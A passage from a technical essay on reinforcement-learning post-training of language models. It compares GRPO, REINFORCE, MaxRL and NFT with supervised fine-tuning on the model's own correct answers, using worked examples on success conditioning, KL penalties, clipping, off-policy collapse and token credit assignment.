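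The claim that the updates have the same form is therefore correct under the conditions that Samineni and colleagues state, but it distinguishes very little, because by the same reasoning REINFORCE would be supervised learning on any task with a 0/1 reward. Those tasks include the robot control and board games that Yuan and Xie present as reinforcement learning at its best. Nor does it follow that GRPO could do without reinforcement learning, because the method it is compared with is itself a policy-gradient method, with the same sampling, verifier and clipping. Samineni and colleagues have a stronger case for their narrower conclusion that training in this setting works by sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome, without trying to find out which steps earned the reward. If treating the history as the state imposes a ceiling, the evidence has to come from what the network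 can learn from its input, since the update would have the same form under a different choice of state.

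## Learning from success as conditioning on success

Yuan and Xie's phrase "outcome-conditioned supervised learning" implies a specific target as well as a weighted log-likelihood. The target is the distribution of the model's own responses given that the verifier accepts them. The first step of policy-gradient training moves the model towards this target, but after many steps the usual procedure can lead to a different distribution.

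### The first step

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. Responses A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05. Response C is wrong and has a probability of 0.75. The success probability is therefore $p = 0.25$. Conditioning on success removes C and divides the other two probabilities by 0.25, which gives A 0.80 and B 0.20. In general, with a 0/1 reward,

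$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p}$$

Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct responses produces samples from $\pi^+$. Fine-tuning on those responses moves the model towards $\pi^+$.

The link with reinforcement learning comes from differentiating $\log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

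The right-hand side is the average gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ over successful samples, which is the SFT gradient on those samples. It also equals the policy gradient $\nabla_\theta p$ divided by $p$, by the second expression.

In the example, let each response have its own logit, an adjustable number that the softmax function converts into a probability. The gradients with respect to the three logits are:

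| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on expected reward | 0.15 | 0.0375 | −0.1875 |
| SFT on the correct responses | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.75 |

Every number in the second row is four times the number above it, because $1/p = 4$. The second row also equals the target distribution minus the current one. For A, this is $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$. With a single prompt, the factor of 4 only changes the step size.

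### Where the two procedures end

After the first step, the result depends on whether the training data stay the same. Suppose we sample a large batch from the original model, keep the correct responses and fine-tune on them until the loss stops falling. The model ends with probability 0.80 on A and 0.20 on B. The ratio of A to B rises above 4 to 1 for a while, since A's logit increases more than B's at the start, but it returns to 4 to 1 because the target is fixed.

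If we draw fresh samples after every small step, as on-policy training does, the target moves with the model. A is more common than B among the new correct samples, so its logit keeps rising faster and nothing brings the ratio of A to B back down. If we follow the average gradient in small steps, A is about 6 times as likely as B when the success probability reaches 50 percent, 16 times at 90 percent and 51 times at 99 percent. Expected reward and $\log p$ give the same figures because, with a single prompt, both objectives move the model along the same path at different speeds.

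Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that under GRPO the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct responses is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so an initial lead grows. They also trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, and nearly all the probability went to the output that had been most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, chance differences between samples determined which one came to dominate. Once a response becomes too rare to appear in the samples, training no longer reinforces it directly.

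The theorem treats responses as having separate parameters. In a language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update on A may also make B more likely, particularly if the two solutions use similar reasoning. The drift in a real model could therefore be weaker or stronger than in the example.

The drift appears when training takes a small gradient step in the logits and then replaces the target before the model has reached it. Resampling alone does not cause it. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) studies the case where each round fits the conditioned distribution exactly before the next round of sampling. Each round then multiplies a response's probability by its success rate and rescales. A and B both have a success rate of 1, so their ratio stays at 4 to 1 however many rounds follow.

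Filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE are therefore two settings of one procedure. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes it as a loop that freezes the current policy, collects its successes and takes $N$ gradient steps to increase their likelihood. With $N = 1$ this is REINFORCE, up to the factor $1/p$. With a large $N$ it is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and the later steps are no longer policy gradients for the current model. Russo points out that the older samples are not out of date in this case, because they define the target.

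Losing B does no harm on this prompt, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of the correct responses, which rises either way. It could do harm on other prompts if B's method works there and A's does not.

### What the KL penalty selects

GRPO's KL penalty, which Samineni and colleagues leave out, connects reinforcement learning to the success-conditioned distribution in a second way, through the best possible policy instead of the first step. Over whole responses, the penalised objective is

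$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

If $\pi$ can be any distribution at all, the unique maximum is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

where $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting this formula shows that the objective equals $\beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta]$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

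With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}$, and leaves the wrong ones alone. With the original model as the reference, the example gives:

| Penalty $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| approaching 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

As the penalty goes to zero, the optimum tends to the base model conditioned on success, provided the base model sometimes succeeds. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) both prove this. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the base model never succeeds, the optimum is the base model itself, whatever the value of $\beta$.

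Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. Without any penalty, a model scores 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B or splits its answers 80 to 20 between them. Even a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the distribution closest to the base model, which is the 80 to 20 split. Its divergence from the base model is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, compared with $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for always answering A and $\log 20 \approx 3.00$ for always answering B.

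Training can miss this optimum even with the penalty. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences are correct, and the conditioned base model would give probability to all of them. In the model being trained, each token depends only on the one before it, so the first token cannot directly affect the third. At $\beta = 0.2$ this model put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97 percent on just one of them.

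A large transformer has no such memory limit within its context, but Dymetman found a similar collapse in a model that could represent the target perfectly. When training started from the base model with a small penalty, the steep early gradient pushed the policy towards one answer before it got near the optimum. Starting from a solution found with a larger penalty reduced the problem considerably. We therefore can't infer from a proof about the best policy which policy gradient ascent will find.

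The direction of the divergence also matters. SFT on filtered samples minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$, which becomes large if the model gives very little probability to any correct response in the target. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta]$, which becomes large if the model produces wrong responses but increases little if it omits some correct ones. The two have the same minimum if the model can match the target, but in practice it usually cannot. In Dymetman's example, the best model by the SFT criterion stayed close to the target but was correct only 39 percent of the time.

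Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of training objectives that runs from one divergence to the other and tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Objectives near the SFT end gave the highest chance of at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, while those near the reinforcement-learning end gave the highest accuracy on a single attempt.

### Older methods built on conditioning

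Learning by imitating one's own successes predates language-model post-training. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal applied to robot control in 2007, collects actions from the current policy and refits the policy to them by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by the reward it led to. When rewards are 0 or 1, this weighting discards failures. Brun and Sun cite a 2022 proof by Štrupl and colleagues that an exact update of this kind is the same as conditioning on success.

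Reward-weighted regression is an application of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between inferring the hidden variables from the data and refitting the model as if the inferred values were known. Here the observation is that the attempt succeeded, and the hidden variable is the response that led to the success. The first step produces $\pi^+$, and the second fits the model to it. Each round raises the success probability or leaves it unchanged. A small policy-gradient update also raises it on average, but moves the model only part of the way to $\pi^+$.

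STaR uses the same loop for written reasoning but adds hints for problems that the model gets wrong. It gives the model the correct answer, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and then trains on that reasoning as though the model had produced it without help. ReST-EM, from 2023, omits the hints. It samples several solutions per problem, fine-tunes on those that pass a 0/1 check, and repeats the process a few times. The name refers to expectation-maximization (EM), with sampling and filtering as the E-step and fine-tuning as the M-step. Both methods restart each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained model, so only the data carry over between rounds.

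STaR's hints address a weakness of plain filtering, which provides no training examples for problems the model never solves. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a full method. It trains a second model to generate reasoning that could lead to a given correct answer, while the main model learns to produce such reasoning without being given the answer. Because hints add information from outside the model, methods that use them are not limited to successes the model finds by itself.

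### Giving the outcome as an input

Another family of methods also trains on failed attempts. Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning (2019) and Decision Transformer (2021) train a model to predict actions from the situation and the outcome that followed, which is usually the return, meaning the total reward of the attempt. To use the model, the operator enters a high return, and the model produces actions that were associated with high returns in the data.

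For the three responses, such a model would train on A and B with the label "success" and on C with the label "failure". If it fit the data perfectly, it would give A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20 when the operator asks for success, as filtering does, and it would produce C when the operator asks for failure. Labelling therefore uses every sample, and a network may learn something from the failures that helps with the successes. The operator can also ask for outcomes that never occurred in the data, but the training does not determine what the model will do in that case.

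GRPO does not tell the model which outcome to produce. If the phrase "outcome-conditioned" fits GRPO at all, it has to refer to filtering.

### When success depends on luck

In the example with three responses, exact conditioning raises the success probability from 25 to 100 percent in one round because A and B are always correct. Improvement is slower when the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

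Suppose a safe action succeeds 90 percent of the time and a risky one 30 percent, and a policy initially chooses each half of the time. Its success rate is 60 percent. Of the successful attempts, three quarters used the safe action and one quarter used the risky one. A policy that imitates these successes still chooses the risky action a quarter of the time, and that action still succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

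| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of choosing the safe action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |

Each round triples the odds of the safe action, because it succeeds three times as often. A method that estimated each action's success rate and chose the better one would reach 90 percent immediately.

Russo proves a formula for the improvement from one exact round. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates across actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, divided by the square of the average success rate. In the first round here, the variance is 0.09 and the average is 0.6, so the success rate improves by $0.09/0.36 = 25$ percent, from 60 percent to 75 percent. For the three responses, the formula gives an improvement of 300 percent, from 25 percent to 100 percent.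 Conditioning improves the policy little if the actions have nearly equal success rates. With rates of 49.5 and 50.5 percent, one round closes 1 percent of the gap to the better action.

Conditioning still finds the best action in the long run, provided the policy started with some chance of choosing it. Brun and Sun prove this for a broad class of decision problems. For a single choice, the remaining gap shrinks geometrically, but problems with many steps may need far more rounds.

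Besides being slow, conditioning on high returns can make the policy worse. Russo discusses two analyses from 2022. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning needs strong assumptions to recover the best policy, chiefly that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the data contain the target return. Paster and colleagues showed that a policy conditioned on very high returns may copy risky actions that happened to succeed. Russo illustrates the problem with 100 actions. One reliably yields a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. Counting an attempt as a success when its reward exceeds a moderately high threshold favours the reliable action. If the threshold is too high, only the risky actions ever exceed it, and the policy gets worse.

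Most of this does not apply to a model that writes a single answer for a deterministic verifier. The same text always gets the same mark, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A first token after which the model succeeds 30 percent of the time differs from the risky action because the later tokens are also the model's choices, and conditioning changes them too. If the model learns the conditioned probability of every token exactly, Russo's analysis implies that its complete responses will follow $\pi^+$ and all be correct. Agents whose tools return unpredictable results do not have this guarantee.

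### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Training on $\log p$ and training on $p$ give different results only when there are many prompts, because the factor $1/p$ then determines which prompts count most. Zhou and colleagues note that rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO implicitly weight questions by the model's accuracy, which favours easy ones. For instance, if we pool all correct samples into one dataset, a prompt with six correct responses out of eight supplies six training examples, while a prompt with one correct response supplies one.

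*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, MaxRL, that moves from one objective to the other as the number of samples grows. It begins with the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is 1 minus pass@k, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, since pass@1 is the expected reward. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives an objective between expected reward and the log-probability of success, with gradient $\nabla_\theta p$ multiplied by $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. At $p = 0.25$ this factor is 1 for $T = 1$, about 2.7 for $T = 4$ and 3.96 for $T = 16$, close to its limit of $1/p = 4$. Getting close to this limit takes many more terms when success is rarer. At $p = 0.01$ the limit is 100, but the factor is only about 15 with 16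 terms.

The factor equals the slope of Davis and Recht's function $h$ for rejection sampling, so the rejection-sampling update with $N$ responses follows the MaxRL gradient with $T = N$ on average, without estimating each term separately. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective that MaxRL optimises, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

The practical version also subtracts the average score of all $N$ responses to reduce noise and skips groups without a correct response, which lowers $T$ to $N - 1$. The advantage becomes $(r_i - \bar{r})/\bar{r}$, so the method divides by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are $+3$ for correct responses and $-1$ for incorrect ones, compared with $+1.73$ and $-0.58$ under GRPO, which are in the same ratio. Leaving aside GRPO's division by length,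 the two methods push in the same direction within each group and differ only in how much weight each group gets, so MaxRL does nothing to stop the drift from B to A.

The difference in weighting had large effects in three experiments with sequence models. The first used a million generated mazes, enough to avoid repeats, to train a transformer with about 3 million parameters. For every value of $k$ in pass@k, GRPO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average of the other responses' rewards as its baseline, also did worse at every $k$ with 128 samples than MaxRL did with 4.

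In the second experiment, a model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO improved faster than MaxRL at first and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak. Pass@k fell sharply under GRPO and RLOO, but under MaxRL it stayed above the base model's level for much of the run.

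The largest experiment trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem and 1,000 updates. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, repeated sampling from the MaxRL model was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as from the GRPO model.

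*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) presents the log-likelihood as the principled objective and expected reward as a workaround. But Davis and Recht argue that when a prompt has many correct responses, $\log p$ has no natural interpretation as a maximum-likelihood estimate, because no particular response is the observed label. The case for MaxRL therefore depends mainly on its results.

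MaxRL's basic update is SFT on the model's own correct answers, averaged for each prompt. This makes it closer to supervised learning than GRPO is, and it performed better in those experiments. The experiments used 0/1 rewards and fresh samples for every update, and they did not test MaxRL with the reused samples and clipping that are common in larger training runs.

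## Wrong answers, reused samples and clipping

GRPO's update matches supervised learning exactly for a correct answer that the model has just sampled. But GRPO also trains on wrong answers, reuses samples after the policy has changed, sets some gradients to zero through clipping, and often includes a KL penalty. Samineni and colleagues leave clipping and the KL penalty out of their derivation.

### Wrong answers on fresh and old samples

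SFT raises the log-probability of an answer, which cannot go above zero, and the gradient fades as the probability approaches 1. Training against a wrong answer lowers its log-probability, which goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that lowering the probability of a wrong answer does not specify what the model should write instead.

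Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this causes trouble on old samples but not on fresh ones. Suppose a wrong response C has probability 0.5, we draw 1,000 responses, and every copy of C gets a weight of −1. The table shows the total push from these copies on C's logit as training makes C less likely.

| Current probability of C | Copies in 1,000 fresh samples | Push from fresh samples | Push from the original samples |
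|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | −250 | −250 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −9.9 | −495 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −500 |

With fresh samples, C disappears from the data as the model learns to avoid it. The original samples always contain 500 copies of C, and their push against it almost doubles as its probability falls. Lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 can raise the success probability by at most one percentage point, but it lowers the logarithm by 4.6, as much as a drop from 1 to 0.01 would. In a real network, C shares parameters with good answers that use much of the same wording, so a push that never fades can damage those too.

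Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and trained on them without resampling. REINFORCE without correction improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs were degenerate and lacked the standard phrase that introduces the final answer.

Their remedy, TOPR, leaves correct answers at a weight of 1, as in SFT. It multiplies the weight of a wrong answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when sampled, capped at 1. When C has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, this factor is 0.02, and the 500 old copies together give a push of −9.9, the same as fresh samples would. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound if and only if this factor can fall to zero. On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving while REINFORCE collapsed.

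Old samples also change the effect of a baseline. On fresh samples the baseline does not affect the average update, so SFT on correct answers alone and the signed version with weights of one half follow the same average gradient. On old samples, including wrong answers does change the average gradient, because lowering the baseline adds the same weight to every response, right or wrong. Le Roux and colleagues show that this added weight pulls the model back towards the policy that generated the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) finds the same effect in AsymRE, a Meta method that sets the baseline below the mean reward.

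Training can collapse even with fresh samples. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value. They drew new samples for every update, but training collapsed after an initial improvement. It stayed stable when they left out every response whose tokens had an average probability above about 0.86. Leaving out only the correct responses above that threshold was not enough to keep it stable, so wrong answers played a part. One explanation they suggest is that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, so even a very small gradient can move the parameters noticeably. The fading push in the table describes only the average gradient.

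### Importance ratios and clipping

Generating responses is expensive, so most training runs make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the samples come from a policy that no longer exists. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

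The fraction is the importance ratio. If a response has become twice as likely since sampling, each old copy counts double.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it varies widely. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The standard GRPO objective avoids this by weighting each token with its own ratio, $\rho_{i,t}$. This ratio corrects for the change in the token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it, so on old samples the average update is not the exact gradient of expected reward.

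Clipping then removes some tokens from the update. For a token with ratio $\rho$ in a response with advantage $A$, the gradient of the clipped score is

$$m\,A\,\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m$ is 0 if $A > 0$ and $\rho > 1 + \varepsilon$, or if $A < 0$ and $\rho < 1 - \varepsilon$. Otherwise $m$ is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.50 at sampling stops receiving a gradient above 0.60 if the answer was correct, and below 0.40 if it was wrong. SFT on the same correct answer would go on raising the probability.

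Clipping thus limits how far a negative weight can lower the token's probability, but only until the next round of sampling, when ratios are measured from the new policy. The probability can then fall by another 20 percent, and after ten such rounds it would be about 0.05. Even within a round the limit is not strict, because updates to other tokens can push this one past it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio and the clipping separately, with two updates per batch. Removing only the factor $\rho$ from the gradient hardly affected stability, but removing only the clipping rule made training unstable. The finding about $\rho$ held for three related algorithms, but one of them, Dr. GRPO, also stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test. Dr. GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which makes its updates smaller.

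The effect of clipping grows with the number of updates per batch. Tian, Xie and Wei trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removed more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned well at first and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the tokens of wrong answers had become far less likely than when they were sampled, similar to response C in the table.

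Ignoring the tokens that came after those whose ratios had become tiny prevented the collapse, while ignoring only the tokens with tiny ratios did not. The later tokens had moderate ratios, but they followed text that the model would now almost never write, and a token's own ratio does not measure how unlikely the preceding text has become. Tian and colleagues therefore dropped an entire wrong answer if any of its tokens had a ratio below a very small threshold. With this rule and only a few rounds of sampling, their method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average.

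### NFT: maximum likelihood for wrong answers

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to train on wrong answers by maximum likelihood. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) starts from the fact that the sampling policy is a mixture of its correct and its wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $\pi^+$ the old policy conditioned on success and $\pi^-$ the old policy conditioned on failure. The aim is to turn the model $\pi_\theta$ into $\pi^+$. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^+$ and solving for the other part gives an implicit model of the wrong answers:

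$$\pi^-_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - p\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-p}$$

This requires no second network. NFT raises $\log \pi_\theta$ on correct answers and $\log \pi^-_\theta$ on wrong ones. Because of the minus sign, making a wrong answer more likely under $\pi^-_\theta$ makes it less likely under $\pi_\theta$.

In the earlier example, the correct responses A and B have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, and the wrong response C has 0.75. At the start, the implicit model gives C a probability of $(0.75 - 0.25 \times 0.75)/0.75 = 0.75$. When $\pi_\theta$ no longer produces C, this probability reaches 1, its upper limit. The objective for wrong answers therefore has a maximum, unlike an objective that uses plain negative weights.

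Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on wrong answers alone leads to $\pi^+$. The proof assumes that the implicit model is a proper distribution, with no negative probabilities. In the example, this limits the probability of A to 0.80 and of B to 0.20. With C at zero, both must reach their limits because probabilities sum to 1. But the loss on C doesn't enforce those limits, since it is just as low for a model that always answers A. The full method also trains on correct answers, and the loss on those determines the proportions of A and B.

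Their second theorem is that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient if every ratio is 1 and each prompt has a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers in the group. The theorem uses a version of GRPO without a KL penalty or division by response length. If two of eight answers are correct, the prompt weight is 1.73, which is also GRPO's advantage for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, differentiating $\log \pi^-_\theta$ gives an additional factor of $-p/(1-p) = -1/3$. The product is −0.58, which is GRPO's advantage for a wrong answer.

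The two methods differ once the policy has moved. The next table shows the factor by which each multiplies a token's original weight, for $p = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the default settings of NFT. NFT applies its formula token by token.

| Token's ratio | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, GRPO | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Correct answer, NFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, GRPO | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
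| Wrong answer, NFT | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

On correct answers, NFT is weighted SFT however far the policy has moved. On wrong answers, its push weakens gradually, where GRPO's stops abruptly.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The 7B model's average rose from 31.6 to 51.7 percent with NFT, compared with 49.5 for GRPO and 51.2 for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. The 32B model's average rose from 29.6 to 59.2 percent with NFT and to 59.9 with DAPO. Differences were larger on some individual benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, where the 32B model reached 37.8 percent with NFT and 44.1 with DAPO.

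The theorem alone does not explain these similar scores, because each round of sampling supplied 16 updates and only the first used fresh samples. The scores are therefore separate evidence that a likelihood-based method can perform about as well as reinforcement learning when samples are somewhat old. NFT still differs from ordinary SFT because its loss requires a verifier, the old policy's probabilities and the success rate on each prompt.

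### The KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the update even on fresh samples. For whole responses, it changes the weight from $r - b$ to

$$r - b - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so a response loses weight as it becomes more likely than under the reference policy, and gains weight as it becomes less likely.

In the example, the best policy for $\beta = 0.5$ gave A 0.57, B 0.14 and C 0.29. The reward minus the penalty term is then 0.48 for all three responses, so with a baseline of 0.48 every weight is zero. If training lowered C's probability to 0.10, its weight would become +0.53 and the next update would make this wrong answer more likely again, which filtered SFT never does. The penalty preserves the reference policy's proportions among equally good answers and keeps the probability of every answer that policy can produce above zero.

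A KL penalty can also make old samples safer. If every response has zero weight at the optimum, it doesn't matter which policy generated the samples. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that updates giving each response a single weight can keep the best policy in place on old samples in only two ways. They can use importance ratios for whole responses, or a KL penalty with the right baseline, which is the average penalised reward in the data. The KL result applies to a variant of GRPO, because the original adds the penalty token by token as a separate term.

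In practice, the penalty is often too weak to matter much. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty coefficient of 0.001 did not stop GRPO from collapsing on fresh samples. When Samineni and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in three of four comparisons on small Qwen models and rose by 4.7 points in the fourth. Leaving the penalty out of the derivation is therefore reasonable for many training runs, but it changes the objective.

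The last table compares each component of GRPO with ordinary SFT on correct answers.

| Component | Match with SFT | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weights on correct answers | Exact | The gradient is that of the log-likelihood, with a weight for each prompt |
| Negative weights on wrong answers | Only on fresh samples | The average update for a prompt has the same direction as SFT on its correct answers |
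| Importance ratio | Only on fresh samples | The ratio is 1 until the policy changes |
| Clipping | Only on fresh samples | No token has moved far enough to lose its gradient |
| KL penalty | None | The weight depends on the distance from a reference policy, and can be positive for wrong answers |

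## One reward for every token

Samineni and colleagues object to the way GRPO gives every token equal credit. They argue that this relaxes the usual premise that an agent chooses each action by the rewards it can expect afterwards. They also blame equal credit for the long responses that this kind of training tends to produce.

### Unbiased but noisy

A standard policy-gradient method weights each token by its return, the total reward from that token to the end of the response. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every token's return is the reward $R$ of the finished response. With a discount of 1 percent per token, a token 500 places before the end would have a return of less than 1 percent of $R$.

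One response's return says little about the worth of any single token, but the average is right. Suppose the policy has chosen token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Averaged over all the ways it might continue, $R$ equals $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the probability of success after that token. If $V(s_t)$ is the probability of success before the token, its true advantage is $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

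The left side uses one number for the whole response, and the right side uses a perfect estimate for each token. The two sides are equal because neither $b$ nor $V(s_t)$ depends on which token the policy picks, and the average score is zero. With rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation only rescales the average update for the prompt.

In a simple example, a response has two tokens. The first is a digit that decides whether the answer is correct, and the second is a full stop or a line break, which the verifier ignores. Each token is a choice between two equally likely options and has its own log-odds parameter. The baseline is one half.

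| Digit | Ending | Reward minus baseline | Push towards the correct digit | Push towards the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Full stop | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Correct | Line break | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | Full stop | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | Line break | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Every sample pushes the model towards the correct digit, while the pushes on the ending cancel. They also cancel within the first two rows and within the last two, so they would still cancel if the model had separate parameters for the ending after each digit.

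Giving every token the same reward adds noise. If the response contained 1,000 irrelevant choices like the ending, each sample would push each of them by 0.25 in a random direction. Together these pushes would be about 32 times as large as the useful one, and averaging over 1,000 responses would bring them down to the same size. Perfect credit for each token would remove them immediately, and methods that give credit to single steps try to get closer to that. In a short run, the model can also pick up a useless habit by chance, such as always ending on a line break.

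In this task, the "return-to-go" from every intermediate state is the final reward. GRPO gives each token that reward minus a baseline, so it does account for the return-to-go, contrary to what Samineni and colleagues write. Rewarding tokens equally is therefore a noisy way of doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The charge of a credit-assignment failure

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive GRPO as a form of REINFORCE but call its shared credit a fundamental failure. They write that GRPO identifies which responses are good but not which tokens within a response are good. This is true of a single response and describes the noise in the example above.

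They also argue that shared credit confines the gradient to very few directions. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Every 50 steps, they collected each response's contribution to the gradient in selected layers and computed the effective rank, $(\sum_i \sigma_i)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of contributions. The effective rank is 1 if all contributions lie along one line and rises as they spread evenly over more directions. It stayed at about 2 for all three group sizes, although the model still learned faster with larger groups.

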